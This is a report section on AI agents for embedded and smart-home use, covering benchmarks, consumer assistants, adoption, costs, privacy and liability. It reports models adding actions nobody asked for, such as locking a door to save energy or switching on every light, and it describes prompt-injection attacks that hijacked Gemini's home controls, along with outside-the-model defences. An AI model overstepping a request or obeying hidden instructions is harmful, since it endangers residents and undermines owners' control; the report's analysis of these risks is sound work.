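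The simulator was a good stand-in for real hardware, as 59 of 60 sampled programs behaved the same way on physical boards. The exception involved a copy of a compass chip that didn't follow the original's datasheet. Better test equipment didn't prevent every failure. In 43% of the failures by agents with full access, the agents overlooked a fault that was visible in their own test results.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran all the tests in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* on real boards. Without any feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87 of 126 tasks right at the first attempt. With short notes by human experts on the quirks of each board and part, it got 120 right. With notes that another Claude model had written from memory, it got 84, slightly fewer than with no notes. It failed two tasks even with the experts' notes and five attempts. One used a clock module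 that needed 5 volts on a board that ran on 3.3. The other used a rotary knob, and manufacturers don't agree on which direction counts as clockwise.

Other results depend heavily on the model and the job:

- García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, used five simulated control tasks, such as keeping a water tank between two levels. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 attempts, the best local model 9 and the smallest none.
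- *DS2Agent* (2026) turns a part's datasheet into a reusable description that agents can consult through MCP. With it, an agent answered 97 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 87 without it, and used 45% fewer tokens.
- Kharlamova, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution*, had agents update drivers after changes to Linux. The updated driver compiled in 56% of 55 cases, an older result that newer models may well beat.

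The firmware tasks specified the wiring or the exact messages the program should exchange with its surroundings. The maker of a cheap lamp may publish neither, and no test asked an agent to work out how a closed commercial product operates. These tests are therefore better evidence about what manufacturers and hobbyists can build than about connecting the devices a family already owns.

### What better code cannot fix

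The argument that coding skill carries over to running devices rests on two advantages of code. People can check it before it runs, and it does the same thing each time. Both advantages are real, but the value of checking depends heavily on the kind of check. In the firmware results, a compiler approved nearly everything, including the programs that failed. Repeatability didn't help in Wactorz, where some correct programs read zero forever because a function they relied on returned an empty record on every call.

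Code also can't make up for missing hardware. In the live test by Kasnesis and colleagues, a user asked for the living-room lights to come on when the living-room door opened, but the home had no door sensor. The setups with local models handling the first steps reported that the sensor was missing. The setup that used Sonnet 5, the best coder in the test, for every step switched on every light in the house. Restricting a model to devices that exist wouldn't prevent this sort of mistake. When models acted on impossible requests in the offline test, 76% of their commands named a real device in the home that wasn't the one the user wanted. A converter like Samsung's can help by rejecting a rule that needs an absent sensor, but the rule still can't run.

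A closed API is a similar obstacle because it leaves the agent with only the phone app. An agent that codes better may find an undocumented way to control the device, but the manufacturer can block that method in the next update.

The code also has to match what the user meant but didn't say. During Samsung's development work, one request gave a threshold of "25 degrees". Opus proposed changing it to 77 because the home's display was set to Fahrenheit. The developers overruled it and decided that a number without a unit should follow the device's own specification. Either version would have run without error. More capable models can make this problem worse. IoTGPT completed fewer requests with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-4o, largely because the newer models added actions that nobody had asked for. When asked to save energy when the house is empty, IoTGPT also locked the door,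 which some owners would want but which could leave a child without a key outside.

### How much of the coding trend reaches the home

Most of the progress in coding should carry over to building home software, if the devices are documented and the agent can test its work realistically. Much less of it should improve how well an assistant handles ordinary requests. A household rule is a short program, and the best coding agents can already complete tasks that take experts hours. The length of task they can complete has recently doubled about every four months, but another doubling won't make a rule for the hall light noticeably better.

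Skill at longer coding tasks matters more for jobs like writing a converter, supporting a new family of devices or cleaning up a neglected installation. A company needs to do some of these jobs only once. A strong model needed many rounds of testing to produce Samsung's converter, but every user of the assistant can now benefit from it through a cheap model. Households may therefore get the gains from coding in jumps, when a platform releases an update, and owners of well-documented devices will get them first.

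The live test on Wactorz gives a rough idea of the limits. Local models failed 8 of the 20 requests that needed a schedule, a rule or a new program. When Sonnet 5 took over the planning and coding, the number of failures fell to five. Three of those five requests ran into problems outside the model, such as the function that returned an empty record, although one of the three succeeded when Sonnet 5 handled every step.

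## What can households use now, and how well does it work?

Households can now get language-model assistants from Amazon, Google and Apple. Many people can try one without buying anything, because Amazon and Google send theirs as software updates to the speakers and displays already in people's homes. Google has also begun to let outside agents such as Claude control the devices connected to its platform.

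### What each product does

Amazon's Alexa+ lets users speak normally, without most of the set phrases the old Alexa required. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), the reviewer could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's name, and could set the lights, thermostat and blinds in one sentence. When told the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It can also write routines from a spoken description and book tables or rides through partners such as OpenTable and Uber. It works on Amazon's Echo displays, recent Echo Dot speakers, some Fire TV products and the Alexa phone app.

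Google's equivalent is Gemini for Home. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists device control, timers, reminders and music among the free functions. Longer spoken conversations and questions about what the cameras recorded during the day require a subscription. Nearly all of Google's speakers can run Gemini for Home, although the oldest ones lack the conversation feature. A household joins early access through the Google Home app. Every compatible speaker in the home then switches over for everyone who lives there, and the household can't go back to the old Google Assistant.

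Google opened Home MCP, its connection for outside AI agents, to early users on 16 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can access every device in the user's Google Home, from Nest doorbells to Matter light bulbs, and the record of past events. Google does not let these agents unlock doors. Early testers asked their agents what the children did when they got home, or how many loads of laundry the machine ran in a week. An agent can also announce through a speaker that it has finished a long task, or write the code for a dashboard that replaces the Google Home app's screens.

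In *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, Li (2026) lists the four agents that Google names: Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw and Google's own Antigravity. Any other agent that can call MCP tools may also connect. ClawBeat's *Your AI agents can now control your Google Home devices* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, includes ChatGPT, which is not one of the four.

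Connecting one of these agents takes some comfort with developer tools. The user has to create a Google Cloud project, turn on the Home API, set up the permission screen, obtain an ID and a secret key, and publish the result as an app. Google suggests letting the agent do the setup. A good coding agent may well manage it, but Constantin noticed that Google's prompt for this still pointed to a test server. Google also warns that connecting an agent can cause "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

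Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, was working on iPhones by October 2026. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) expected Gemini to win the comparison but preferred Siri AI for everyday tasks because it works better with other companies' apps. In November, Apple began selling HomeView, a 7-inch square display for the kitchen counter or the wall. Apple designed it to recognise up to six people by their faces and show each of them their own messages and calendar. Siri AI can act across apps or use personal information only with a paired iPhone or iPad recent enough to run Apple's AI features. Without one, it can still hold a conversation, answer general questions and find music.

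HomeView can control only devices that work with Apple Home, Apple's home platform. Horaczek (2026), in *Apple HomeView smart home hub review*, advises people whose cameras, locks or sensors don't work with Apple Home to plan their upgrades before buying. The wall version needs a mount, and the cheapest, at $59.95, comes without a power adapter. Pandey (2026), in *Apple's smart home revolution starts today with HomeView and Apple TV 4K*, reports that on the day HomeView went on sale, LG and Schneider Home opened preorders for the first home accessories that carry Apple's branding alongside the maker's.

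The Pet Care Assistant that Samsung added to SmartThings in September is much more limited and only sets up routines for pet care.

People can also run an agent such as OpenClaw themselves. They install it, choose its language model and decide which tools it may use. Home Assistant could already give outside agents access to a home's devices through MCP, so Google's announcement mainly helps people whose devices are on Google's platform. People who run their own agent pay whatever the model costs to use and have to spend time fixing things when something breaks.

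Much of what households can get still depends on where they live. SmartHome Kompass' *Ich rede täglich mit Gemini* (2026) reports that Alexa+ arrived in Germany in May 2026, more than a year after the first American customers received it. Apple sells HomeView in seven countries, none of them in the European Union, according to Levytam's *Apple HomeView Smart Display Now Available for $299* (2026).

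| Product | Countries | Price | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Include the United States and Germany | Free with Amazon Prime, otherwise $20 a month in the US | Automatic on the latest Echo devices |
| Gemini for Home | 20, in early access | Free for basic functions; camera search needs a $20-a-month plan | Opt in through an app |
| Home MCP | United States, in English | The same $20-a-month plan, plus any charge for the agent | Developer tools |
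| HomeView | Seven | $299 | Buy the display; pair an iPhone or iPad for all functions |

In the United States, Alexa+ costs $20 a month on its own but is included with Prime, which costs $15 a month.

### From announcement to release

In September 2023, Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa built on a language model. Amazon said it would turn up the heating when someone said "I'm cold", carry out several requests from one sentence and set up routines by voice. The company expected to start inviting US customers to a free preview within months, and admitted that Alexa would make mistakes. Consumer Reports tried much the same features two years later.

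Amazon began releasing Alexa+ in March 2025, 18 months after the demonstration. Early access was due to last until at least January 2026. By about August 2026, according to Forkast, Alexa+ had replaced the old Alexa on every supported Echo in the United States. American customers who didn't join early access therefore waited between 28 and 35 months after the demonstration.

| Product | First shown | First release | Wider release |
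|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | September 2023 | March 2025, after 18 months | All supported US Echo devices by about August 2026, after up to 35 months |
| Gemini for Home | May 2025 | October 2025, after 5 months | Existing users in 19 countries could opt in from May 2026, after 12 months; still early access |
| Home MCP | September 2026 | September 2026 | None yet |
| HomeView | October 2026 | November 2026, after 1 month | On general sale from the start, with Siri AI in beta |

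The start date for Gemini for Home is that of the developer conference where Google (2026) says it "introduced the Gemini era for Google Home". Home MCP took a little longer than the table suggests to reach everyone eligible. On the day of the announcement, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* that subscribers would get access "in the coming weeks".

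HomeView was delayed for much longer than its one-month gap suggests. *Apple HomeView* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) recounts 2024 reports that Apple was aiming for March 2025, which would make the product 20 months late. In July 2025, *Apple's all-new smart home hub is no longer likely to launch* (Burkhardt, 2025) relayed a report that the launch had slipped past the end of that year as well. Apple executives later told The Verge that they had been waiting for Siri AI, the assistant that was supposed to run on the display.

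These gaps between announcement and release therefore depend a good deal on when a company announces its product. Amazon showed its assistant long before it was ready, while Apple waited until a month before the sale. Even the gap for Alexa+ is short if measured from February 2025, when Amazon announced it under that name. The time from first working prototype to release might be a better measure, but companies rarely say when they had a prototype.

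Parts of a product can also arrive late. In February 2025, Amazon promised a new phone app and a website for Alexa+. The website appeared in late 2025, but at the end of that year Consumer Reports found the app largely unchanged.

### How many people use them?

A company can offer an assistant to many more people than turn it on, and some of those who do will never use it to control connected devices such as lamps.

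Many people have access. In May 2026, Google let all existing users in the 19 countries it then covered opt in, except those with work accounts or supervised children's accounts, according to release notes published by the Android news site Droid Life. Other companies can also offer Google's features to their own customers, as the phone company AT&T has done by building Gemini features into its home security service.

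Counting the homes that have an upgraded assistant could overstate demand, because the count would include people who would rather have the old one back. Amazon replaced the old Alexa with Alexa+ on supported devices in the United States, so a household can have it without having sought it out. Google's users have to choose the upgrade, but one person's choice changes the whole home and nobody can reverse it.

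Home MCP must have far fewer users than either, because its users need to live in the United States, pay for Google's more expensive plan and set up a cloud project.

The best-known totals count devices instead of people. In 2023, Amazon said that customers had connected more than 400 million smart-home devices to Alexa. Droid Life's *Google Opens Public Developer Beta for Home APIs* reports over 600 million for Google Home. Adding the two would count some devices twice, because one device can belong to several platforms, like the Consumer Reports reviewer's motorised kitchen curtain, which both Alexa and Siri can open. Neither total shows how many devices get commands from a language model.

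Amazon said in its 2023 announcement that customers used Alexa to control their devices "hundreds of millions of times each week". If that means between 200 million and 900 million times, a rough estimate is that the average device received between one command every two weeks and a little over two a week. Millions of customers had more than 20 devices. At the average rate, a home with 20 would give 10 to 45 commands a week, far fewer than the 20 a day in the earlier example of a household's failures. If an assistant carried out 94% of commands correctly, the household would see a failure about every 12 days at the lower rate and between two and three a week at the higher one.

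The estimate has weaknesses. It comes from the old Alexa, and people may use an assistant more if they find it easier to talk to. Many plugs and sensors also rarely get a spoken command. Alexa started 40% of smart-home actions itself, without a spoken command, so routines and other automatic features already ran a substantial part of the smart home before language models arrived.

### What works in reviewers' homes

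Most reviewers agree that the new assistants understand people better than the old ones did. Their complaints are mainly about what happens next.

The Consumer Reports reviewer used Alexa+ from October 2025 until about the end of the year. The reviewer owns more than 70 connected devices and had been moving them away from Alexa because the old assistant had become unreliable. Alexa+ worked well enough that the reviewer paused the move. When the reviewer asked it to turn on the garden lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, it wrote a working routine that covered 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. It also understood the reviewer's five-year-old son almost every time, despite his pauses and repeated words.

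Consumer Reports reviewed Alexa's voice control favourably, although for weeks Alexa didn't recognise the kitchen curtain, which Siri handled without trouble, and it got both addresses wrong when it tried to order an Uber. The "buggy" controls that Forkast cites from the review were the buttons in the Alexa phone app, which the reviewer found slower and clumsier than the apps from Apple, Google and Samsung.

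The Verge was much less impressed in the same season. *Alexa Plus is smarter* found that the assistant fell short of expectations most obviously in the smart home. The technology writer Siegler quotes a review in which lights and thermostats responded fast enough, possibly because the commands travelled over a local Matter connection, but a song or the weather forecast could take more than 10 seconds. The old Alexa followed the reviewer's command "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes", but Alexa+ gave no consistent response in a dozen attempts. Sometimes it replied that it needed to create a routine, which it then didn't run, and at other times it turned the fan on and never turned it off.

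These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both homes, Alexa+ could turn on a bathroom fan but couldn't reliably turn it off 15 minutes later. That is a scheduled command, a kind that also caused trouble in simulated homes. Consumer Reports' success with the garden lights shows that Alexa+ could sometimes get a stored rule right, though one routine is not much evidence.

Alexa+ also has trouble with appliances that have their own way of working. In The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), the reviewer asks it to run a coffee routine on a Bosch machine, and it gives a different reason for failing almost every time. The Daily Perspective's *Amazon's Alexa+ experiment shows promise, but hardware and speed issues persist* (2026) reports slow replies and trouble with a bathroom fan and a coffee maker. These are the same two appliances as in The Verge's account, so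 the later article may not be independent evidence.

For a household that already had a working voice assistant, the worst failures are in tasks the old assistant could do. 9to5Mac quotes Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who tried the limited preview of Alexa+ and found it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks". Roose judged it too unreliable to recommend. Writing in July, Del Rey (2025) was more favorable in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, but stressed that the article was not a formal review.

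Gemini for Home has also been criticized as slow. Around August 2026, Forkast reported that the hosts of The Verge's podcast found it slower than the old Google Assistant. One host, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, had also reviewed Alexa+, so some of the best-known criticism of both products comes from the same person and is probably based on use in the same home.

Reviewers tested Apple's HomeView for only about a week, which is too short to show whether its assistant will fail one evening in ten. Snell (2026), in *HomeView review*, had never been satisfied with displays from Amazon and Google and found Apple's faster and better in many ways, but was disappointed by its home controls. The main control screen could turn a dimmable light on only at full brightness, and to dim it Snell had to open another app, find the lamp and swipe. A software update could easily fix that. The Tom's Guide reviewer,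 in *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week*, had expected "a lot more", while TechRadar's, in *I spent 8 days with an Apple HomeView in my kitchen*, now picks up an iPhone less often. Apple also warns that usage limits may apply to Siri AI, which is launching in English only.

### What updates have fixed

Google's May 2026 release notes show fairly clearly what had been going wrong with Gemini for Home. Google reduced how often the assistant wrongly said that it couldn't play music or control the lights. The assistant also responded more consistently to "set brightness to 0" and to requests for a room to be "a little warmer", and got better at working out which of several timers a person meant. Users could now combine more actions in one sentence, such as lowering the blinds, dimming the lights and starting a podcast.

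The same update let cameras trigger routines. A user can describe an event, such as a car door left open or a raccoon near the bin, and choose what the home should do when a camera detects it. A conventional motion sensor can't distinguish a raccoon from a cat. The camera feature will make different mistakes, however. Google says it is still learning and advises people to describe only things the camera can see clearly.

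Google also reports faster everyday commands in its notes, but gives no response times. The Verge's hosts still found the assistant slow about three months later, so either the gains were small or it had been much slower before.

Alexa+ has a patchier record. The kitchen curtain in the Consumer Reports home began to work after some weeks, without explanation. A feature for saving documents failed at first and later worked, but two weeks after storing a recipe, the assistant needed prompting to find it. Two reviewers' experiences suggest that Uber bookings improved between late 2025 and August 2026. The coffee machine was still causing trouble when The Verge returned to the subject at the end of 2025.

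Some of the early problems may have come from old hardware. Tuohy, quoted by Tangermann, described Alexa+ as "running on underpowered hardware" with only a superficial connection to the home. Newer devices should make the screen less sluggish, but they can't keep a model from failing to turn off a fan.

### A test of 135 tasks

In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue, a former technology columnist for The New York Times, gave the assistant 135 tasks, and it got about half of them right. Amazon had lent him a new 11-inch Echo Show for the review, so an old speaker can't explain the failures. If the tasks had been a random sample of what people ask for, the true success rate would probably lie between 42% and 58%.

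Many of the tasks used to test Alexa+ came from Amazon's own list of advertised features (Bergmann, 2026, *Alexa+ versagt im Test*), so they weren't a random sample. Simple conversation and Uber bookings went reasonably well. When Pogue ordered food, the assistant got stuck in a loop and ignored details it had already received. Asked to find a tradesman "ASAP", it replied "I'm Alexa, not Shaq!", a reference to the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. It also quoted wrong prices for ordinary orders.

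Pogue's result is therefore a good reason to doubt Amazon's advertising, but it is a poor estimate of how often Alexa+ turns on the right lamp. Ordering food depends on a partner company's service and several rounds of questions, any of which can go wrong, while turning on a light takes one command. The overall score of about 50% can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94% on simple commands in a simulated home, because the different tasks could explain most of the gap.

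The live trial by Kasnesis and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often home control works. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40 of 46 requests, or 87%, though with so few requests the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 94%. The trial used a self-run system with a strong model, and its requests were chosen to include schedules and new programs. A family that mostly switches lights might get better results, if someone in the house is willing to maintain the system.

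## What speeds up or slows down the spread of these agents?

An assistant that works well in one home can still take years to reach most others. Researchers disagree about how long AI will take to spread. They mostly discuss chatbots and office work, but many of their arguments also apply to agents that run household devices.

### Two views of how fast AI spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI, like electricity and computers, will spread as fast as people and institutions change. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into four stages: a new capability, a product that uses it, early adoption, and adaptation, when people change how they live or work because of it. A better model speeds up the first stage, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

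In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so the rapid growth in coding ability is not evidence against their argument.

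People who expect rapid spread argue that AI needs little new equipment. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) attributes fast adoption to AI's usefulness, existing digital infrastructure and the fact that people can use it by typing or speaking, without training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the more ambitious argument that very capable systems might solve their own deployment problems, in which case the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide. Google's suggestion that users let an agent set up its own connection to their home is a small example of this idea.

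The historical figures support the second camp, at least for chatbots. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet took about five years from its first mass-market release to reach a similar level, and personal computers took about 12. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six, but later technologies spread faster. If ChatGPT had followed that trend, it would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of the population, but 10% were using it weekly after just under two.

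Narayanan and Kapoor object to the most popular statistic about how fast AI spreads, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends have joined, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. The chart also stops after two months, when most users were curious early adopters. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users.

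That objection is stronger against the chart than against the surveys, which cover a longer period and show use still rising. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) put use at 54.6%, up 10 percentage points in a year, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62% for May 2026. Still, use is growing by roughly ten points a year, while the length of coding task the best models could complete grew about twelvefold in the year to February 2026.

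People also use AI less than these totals suggest. Only about a quarter of the users in Stanford's summary, or around 16% of everyone surveyed, use AI every day. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, found fewer users but more frequent use, with 49% of adults using chatbots and 24% using them daily. The surveys used different questions, so it is uncertain how many people use AI daily, but both put the share well below half the population. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the published version of the St. Louis Fed research, estimates that AI assisted with 1% to 7% of all working hours in late 2024.

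The effect of defaults is one detail in this dispute that matters for homes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of reasoning rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the reasoning model automatically. People who had ignored the option for a year began using it once they no longer had to choose it. Amazon relies on the same effect when it automatically replaces the old Alexa.

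Chatbots also ran on equipment that people had already spent decades buying. A new chatbot user in 2022 needed only a browser, whereas a new computer owner in 1982 had to buy the computer. Whether home agents can spread as chatbots did depends on how much of the equipment they need is already in place.

### What people own, and how long they keep it

New assistants can run on many devices that people already own. Google's runs even on the original Google Home speaker, which went on sale in 2016, according to 9to5Google.

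The devices that an assistant could control are much less common. Gottfried and colleagues asked about thermostats, doorbells and vacuum cleaners in two steps, first whether people had one and then whether it used AI:

| Device | US adults who have one | US adults whose device uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 35% | Not asked separately |
| Doorbell | 68% | 18% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 92% | 13% |
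| Thermostat | 90% | 11% |

These figures probably understate how many homes an agent could control. The thermostat question described models that learn a household's heating patterns, so an owner whose thermostat only connects to Wi-Fi may have answered no. The survey's home-device questions also left out lamps, plugs and locks. Even so, most American homes have a thermostat but few have a smart one, and a software update can't add a network connection to a thermostat that lacks the hardware for it.

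Software reaches people far faster than hardware does. Epoch AI notes that half of eligible iPhones moved to the next major version of Apple's operating system in about five weeks, and 70% in about five months. Suppose thermostats last ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year. If half of all new ones are smart, the share of people with a thermostat who have a smart one would rise from 13% today to about 32% in five years. If every new one were smart, it would reach about 57%. Any appliance that people replace only when it breaks will follow a similar path.

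Households can make some older devices controllable by adding a cheap connected part. A smart plug lets an agent switch an old lamp on and off, and a smart bulb also lets it dim the light. This works poorly for complicated appliances, because a plug can cut the power to a dishwasher but can't choose a programme or report how long the cycle has left.

### Does an agent need Matter?

Matter, a shared standard, should make new devices easier to connect, and more cheap devices are becoming available. In November 2025, IKEA announced 21 new products that use Matter.

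However, agents can also control devices that don't support Matter. The interfaces that Google offers to other companies already give access to "hundreds of millions of devices", many of them older products that connect through their makers' own services. An agent can control these through Google without knowing which standard each device uses. But the connection depends on every company involved. If a lamp maker closes its service, the lamp may lose its connection even though it still works. This is less likely to happen to a device that takes Matter commands over the home network.

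Google also wants to help other manufacturers build hardware for its assistant faster. In May 2026 it expanded a programme that gives them tested designs, including the chips, sensors and microphones, which it says lets them skip several years of research. That would bring new speakers and displays to market sooner, though households would still have to decide to buy them.

### Who pays for the model?

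Price hardly slows the spread of the basic assistants, which many households get at no extra charge. It matters more for outside agents, which need Google's $20-a-month plan.

Few people pay for AI at that level. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid subscription in April 2025, and the share had been falling because free users were joining faster. If 5% of smart-speaker owners paid for such a connection, fewer than 2% of American adults would have one. The figure could be higher because some households already pay Google for camera recordings, but a feature in an expensive plan can't spread the way a free one can.

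The cost of running a model depends mostly on how often it runs. Samsung put the cost of writing a household routine at about 0.7 US cents. An average home with 20 Alexa devices might give 10 to 45 commands a week, which would cost between 7 and 32 cents at that price. A company can absorb that cost or recover it through a membership fee.

An agent that watches the home continuously would cost more. One call every five minutes makes 288 calls a day, which at the same price comes to about $2 a day, or $60 a month. The actual cost would depend on the model and how much camera footage it had to process. Samsung avoids this expense by relying on stored routines. Cheaper models will make more jobs worth the cost, and many household requests are simple enough not to need the best models.

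Running the model at home removes the charge for each request and keeps more information inside the house. It can also take little hardware. *AdaHome* ran a model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The computer costs £200 to £300, about as much as one to two years of a $20 monthly subscription.

To make such a small model useful, AdaHome first sorts each request. "Turn on bedroom light" names a device and an action, so the model turns it straight into a command. "The room is too hot" needs some interpretation, so the model writes a very short draft of its reasoning before the command. Software then checks that the device and the setting exist, and sends the command back to the model for correction if they don't. In its developers' tests, AdaHome was up to three times faster than the other designs using the same model.

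Its success rate on direct commands, 86.7%, is too low for controlling the lights in a home. Larger local models do better, and in the live test of Wactorz they fell behind Claude Sonnet 5 mainly on requests that needed a schedule, a rule or a new program. Local control is therefore close to practical for simple commands, but someone has to buy the computer, install the software and fix it when it fails. That limits it to enthusiasts for now, unless a manufacturer builds it into a product.

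### Why more access brings more risk

An agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more of a person's data and devices. If it can read email, for example, it can turn up the heating when a guest writes that they will arrive early. The same access also exposes it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

The weakness comes from how language models take in text. The user's request, the system's rules and the guest's email all reach the model as tokens in one input. Developers mark which part is which and train models to obey only the user, but the training makes this more likely without guaranteeing it. A language model can therefore mistake a sentence in an email for a command from its owner, which a conventional program that displays the email can't do.

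In August 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that such an attack could reach devices in a home through Google's Gemini assistant, including lights, window shutters and a boiler. They had warned Google beforehand, and Google added protections. The attack didn't require breaking into the devices or guessing a password, because the assistant already had permission to control them.

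Better models resist these attacks more often, but an attacker can try many homes. If one attempt in a thousand works, a message sent to a million assistants succeeds about a thousand times. A failure rate that would be excellent for ordinary mistakes can be unacceptable when attackers are looking for the failures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

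Companies respond by putting some limits outside the model. Google does not let outside agents unlock doors. It also says on a help page that its Gemini phone app, when connected to the home, can't perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. This approach is older than language models in the home. Google's *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* requires developers to include a second check of the user's identity before any action that leaves a device unprotected, such as unlocking a door.

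A fixed block works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that many safety limits should be placed outside AI systems, where a more capable model can't remove them. But fixed blocks make agents less convenient. For example, an agent that is blocked from unlocking doors can't let in someone standing in the rain with shopping bags.

Asking the user for confirmation is a milder limit, and its value depends on when the software asks. AdaHome shows the user its plan before carrying out ambiguous requests, which its developers present as a safeguard for actions like unlocking doors. But as they describe it, a direct command such as "Unlock the front door" skips this step, so an attacker could avoid it by giving a clear command. Requiring confirmation every time the software is asked to unlock a door, however the request is worded, would be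 safer.

It makes sense for an agent to ask for confirmation only before a short list of actions that could let someone into the home, spend money or cause damage. A person who had to approve every change to a lamp would soon approve requests without reading them, or go back to using the switch.

An agent that is blocked from operating a lock can still read the home's records. Through Google Home, an agent can get months of records about doors, lights and cameras, which show when a family is usually out. To protect that information, a platform would have to limit what the agent can read, for instance to the last hour or to certain rooms.

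### What people are willing to allow

Americans are wary of AI companies. In the Pew survey, 71% expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. About six in ten had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Almost two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Such opinions don't predict behaviour well. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm them and society, yet younger adults use chatbots more. Many people evidently use a product from a company they don't trust if the product is convenient enough.

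Among adults who don't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave concern about their personal information and 45% gave doubts about the answers' accuracy. Only 29% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months. Non-users make up about half of all adults, so roughly 28% of adults don't use chatbots and give privacy as a major reason.

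Pew asked about chatbots, and people may feel differently about an agent that runs their home. They could find it more useful, since everyone has a home to look after, or more intrusive. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026), a trade-press survey of 2,299 American adults, offers a hint. It found that people are growing more comfortable with agents that decide and act, but set firm limits where money is involved.

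Even among technology enthusiasts, most want limits on AI's access to their homes. When Bhutani described giving Claude access to Home Assistant, Android Authority asked its readers whether they would trust AI with their smart homes. Of 396 votes, 30% were for full access, 35% for read-only access with guardrails, 19% for troubleshooting only and 16% for none. These readers are far keener on technology than the public, so public support for full access is probably lower than 30%.

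The same article shows how hard it is to judge what a privacy measure achieves. Bhutani connected Claude to the Home Assistant server through a program on a local computer, which kept the server off the public internet and protected it from strangers. But Claude runs on Anthropic's machines, so the details it summarised, including the bedroom's temperature and humidity, still left the house.

### One home, several people

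Unlike a phone, which usually has one owner, a thermostat may serve several people who disagree about how to use it. One person's opt-in to Gemini for Home applies to the whole household, and Google extends it to eligible devices added later. This helps the assistant spread, but it also means that some people live with an agent they never chose.

Platforms have begun to give people different levels of access. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reports that parents can add children under 13, who can then switch lights, play music or unlock the front door after school. A ten-year-old may therefore have a permission that Google denies to Claude. This difference is reasonable because a stranger could more easily send the same hidden instruction to many AI agents than to many children.

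Personalisation is harder to share. AdaHome remembers which devices people switched on after similar requests and gives each memory a weight:

w = S³ · e^(−0.1·d)

Here S measures how similar in meaning the old request is to the new one, with 1 for identical meaning. The number of days since the old request is d. The weight halves in about a week. To decide whether a lamp should be on, AdaHome adds up the weights of the memories in which the lamp was on and divides by the total weight.

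Suppose one partner said "I want to relax" three days ago and wanted the lamp off, and the other said the same thing yesterday but wanted it on. The weights are 0.74 for off and 0.90 for on, so the estimated chance that the lamp should be on is 55%, which matches neither partner's preference. The formula doesn't account for who is speaking, and adding that would help only if the assistant could reliably tell voices apart.

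Even perfect recognition would not settle whose wishes the agent should follow. Some parents will welcome an agent that can search the camera clips for what the children did after school. A teenager, a lodger or a partner might object to the same search, but they have no say if the platform lets only the person who set up the account decide.

### Who is liable when something goes wrong?

If an agent turns off the heating in January while a family is away and a pipe bursts, the fault could lie with the model's developer, the home platform, the thermostat's maker or the owner who connected them. Google warns users about undesired behaviour, but that warning doesn't settle who pays for the damage.

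The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make European law clearer by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can be liable if a defect causes injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. The injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the damage, but a court can presume them when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. This could matter a great deal when nobody can reproduce an agent's decision.

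The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost when an agent orders the wrong sofa. It also exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity, so someone who assembles a home agent from such software may have no company to claim against.

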